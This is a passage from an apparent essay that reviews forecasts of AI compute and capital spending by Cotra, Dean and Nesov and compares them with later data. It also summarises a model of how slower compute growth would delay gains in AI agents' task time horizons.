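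Cotra's main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, the improvements that let developers get the same result with less compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with later data from Epoch AI. The spending and price inputs were close, but algorithms improved about 200% a year, compared with the roughly 30% Cotra had assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition and said that this part of the model had received the least research.

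Cotra's inputs implied that training capacity, adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data gave 10.7-fold, and the error compounded each year. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was in the 2050s, but according to Astral Codex Ten, putting Epoch AI's data into a later version of the model moves the date to about 2030. A good estimate of capital can therefore still lead to a poor forecast of AI capabilities.

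### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI research becomes automated and quickly leads to superintelligence. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated the compute behind the scenario from chip production instead of a budget. Dean expected chips to become 35% more efficient each year and the total chip area produced to grow 65% a year, limited by packaging and high-bandwidth memory. The world's stock of AI compute would then grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027.

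| | Dean's forecast | Outcome or current estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute produced, 2025 | 11 million H100-equivalents | More than 10 million sold |
| Compute produced, 2026 | 25 million | About 33 million sold |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 42 million in service |
| AI data centre spending, 2026 | $600bn | About $720bn |
| Leading developer's compute spending, 2025 | $12.5–16bn | $16bn |
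| Leading developer's compute spending, 2026 | $30–40bn | About $50bn |

The table has ranges because Dean gives two sets of figures for the leading developer's spending. The outcomes for 2026 are partly extrapolated. Dean's forecast is the most accurate of the four on compute, though it also had the least time to go wrong. Its largest errors are in 2026, when both production and spending grew faster than Dean expected.

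How developers divide their compute was harder to predict. Dean assumed that in 2025 the leading developer would use 40% of its compute for training runs, 5% for research experiments and 30% for serving users. Epoch AI finds that about half of OpenAI's compute went to inference that year. If final training runs took a tenth of the R&D compute, they used about 5% of its total compute. Dean's 40% may include more kinds of training, but the gap suggests that the fraction used for the largest run is much less certain than total compute.

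### How far capex forecasts missed

Wall Street's January consensus for 2026 capex was about $485 billion, a third below the July figure of about $730 billion, according to The Next Web. If the July figure is about 70% higher than 2025 spending, in line with Epoch AI's trend, the January consensus implied growth of only 13%.

Much of the revision came from analysts raising their estimates to match the companies' own guidance. January guidance from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft added up to about $640 billion. If the consensus covered the same companies, that guidance accounts for almost two thirds of the $245 billion increase. Higher component prices explain part of the rest. TrendForce and Dell'Oro have also raised their forecasts.

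Cutting the central 2026 AI budget by a third, to match the January consensus, lowers the estimated year-end stock by only about 13%. But the error would continue into 2027 as late deliveries arrived and that year's growth started from too low a base.

Updating the estimate after each round of quarterly guidance is a safer way to correct for this than adding analysts' usual error to the consensus. Adding the error would have helped in 2026, but it would make the forecast worse in the first year that companies cut spending.

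### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) argues that the largest training systems will grow much more slowly once developers can no longer multiply their budgets. A training system here means all the connected hardware available for one run, and its cost is the full price of building it.

| Year | Training system | Operations per second (16-bit) | Cost |
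|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100 chips, for GPT-4 | 7 × 10¹⁸ | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | 10²⁰ | $4–5bn |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips at Abilene | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28bn |
| 2028 | Extrapolated | 1.5 × 10²² | $140bn |
| 2030 | Extrapolated | – | $770bn |

From 2022 to 2026, computing power grows about 3.55-fold a year. Compute per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and larger budgets account for the rest. Nesov considers $140 billion borderline plausible in 2028 but thinks $770 billion in 2030 probably can't happen unless AI has become far more capable by then.

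In Nesov's projection, the largest systems grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. If budgets then stop growing, only the 1.4-fold yearly improvement remains, and another 2,000-fold increase takes more than 22 years, until about 2050.

The forecast for 2026 was accurate. OpenAI's site in Abilene reached about 1.02 million H100-equivalents in late November. Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt implies that the site cost about $31 billion, slightly more than Nesov expected.

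The 2028 system looks too large for that year. It would provide about 15 million H100-equivalents, roughly four times what Epoch AI projects for Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028. Nesov himself wrote in the discussion below the essay that 5-gigawatt sites for a single company might not come until 2029–2031. A developer could still train across several sites.

Developers may reach the limit of what they can afford later than Nesov expected. In the same discussion, Nesov estimated that a hyperscaler could afford about $80 billion of capex a year. Amazon's 2026 capex figure is 2.75 times that. Nesov has the cost of the largest systems growing 2.35-fold a year, so if the largest affordable system rises in proportion to capex, developers would reach the limit about 14 months later. A $770 billion system built over 2029 and 2030 would take a third of the world's AI budget for those years if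 annual spending stays at its 2027 level, or about a fifth if it grows 25% a year.

Revenue has also grown quickly. Nesov suggested that AI companies might settle at around $100 billion of yearly revenue if AI did not get much better. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and reportedly approached $45 billion by May. One reply to Nesov recommended tracking revenue because investors can see what their last investment earned before they fund the next.

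A commenter also replied that Nvidia's profit margins would probably shrink when investment slowed, making compute cheaper. Nesov answered that margins are at most about 60% of a system's cost, so eliminating them would save only 2.8 of the 22 years. Nesov later put Nvidia's margin at about 25% of a data centre's cost, and eliminating that would save less than a year.

The same commenter also estimated growth from the supply side. After the boom, chip production might grow 30% a year and chip efficiency 20%, so compute would grow 1.56-fold a year. Nesov accepted a similar rate after allowing for budgets that still rise about 10% a year, and moved the date for the second 2,000-fold increase from 2050 to 2045. Both now expected growth to slow until compute doubled about a third as often as before.

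The most serious objection is that the slowdown could be worse, because chip makers pay for research out of their sales. If spending on chips levels off, chips may also improve more slowly. Nesov agreed that this was possible but noted that the long-run improvement in compute per dollar had continued through many earlier changes in how chip makers achieved it.

### What slower compute growth would do to capabilities

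In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate how a slowdown in compute growth would affect AI agents. They measure agents by METR's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that an agent completes with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

Their model has three steps:

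1. The time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. In the long run, their growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute.
3. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rate of the time horizon is a constant multiple of the growth rate of total R&D compute.

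In symbols:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Here γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute, λ measures how strongly research responds to experimental compute, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Growth rates are logarithmic, so slowing from quadrupling to doubling every year halves the rate. The time horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

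Longer tasks are delayed more, because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. If AI needs four more doublings when compute growth halves, those doublings take 56 months instead of 28. Eight doublings take 112 months instead of 56, so the delay grows from just over two years to almost five.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which growth slows after about 2028. The model projects that agents will complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

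These dates depend on γ staying constant as compute grows. To test this, the paper compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. A single value of γ fits well over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but the gains level off slightly for the largest models. Allowing for this makes the delays longer, with week-long tasks coming seven years late instead of two.

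A more debatable assumption is that compute, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If their number keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth slows the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms faster and faster without extra compute. If that happened, a limit on capital would slow AI much less.

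The historical data cannot show whether growth in compute drove the growth in the time horizon. Both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so anything else that grew steadily, such as research staff, could explain the trend equally well. A period in which compute growth slowed while researchers kept getting more productive would be a much better test.

With Nesov's figures, the model implies that the time horizon would double about every 26 months if growth in R&D compute fell from 3.55-fold to 1.4-fold a year. At the 1.55-fold rate that Nesov and the commenter later agreed on, it would double about every 20 months.

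A slowdown in compute might take a while to show in AI progress. Whitfill and colleagues expect algorithmic progress to adjust within months while compute is growing quickly, and somewhat more slowly after a slowdown. Someone replying to Nesov guessed that algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve even if companies stopped adding compute and staff altogether, because they would learn to use their existing resources more efficiently. If so, a slowdown in compute by 2029 would become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.
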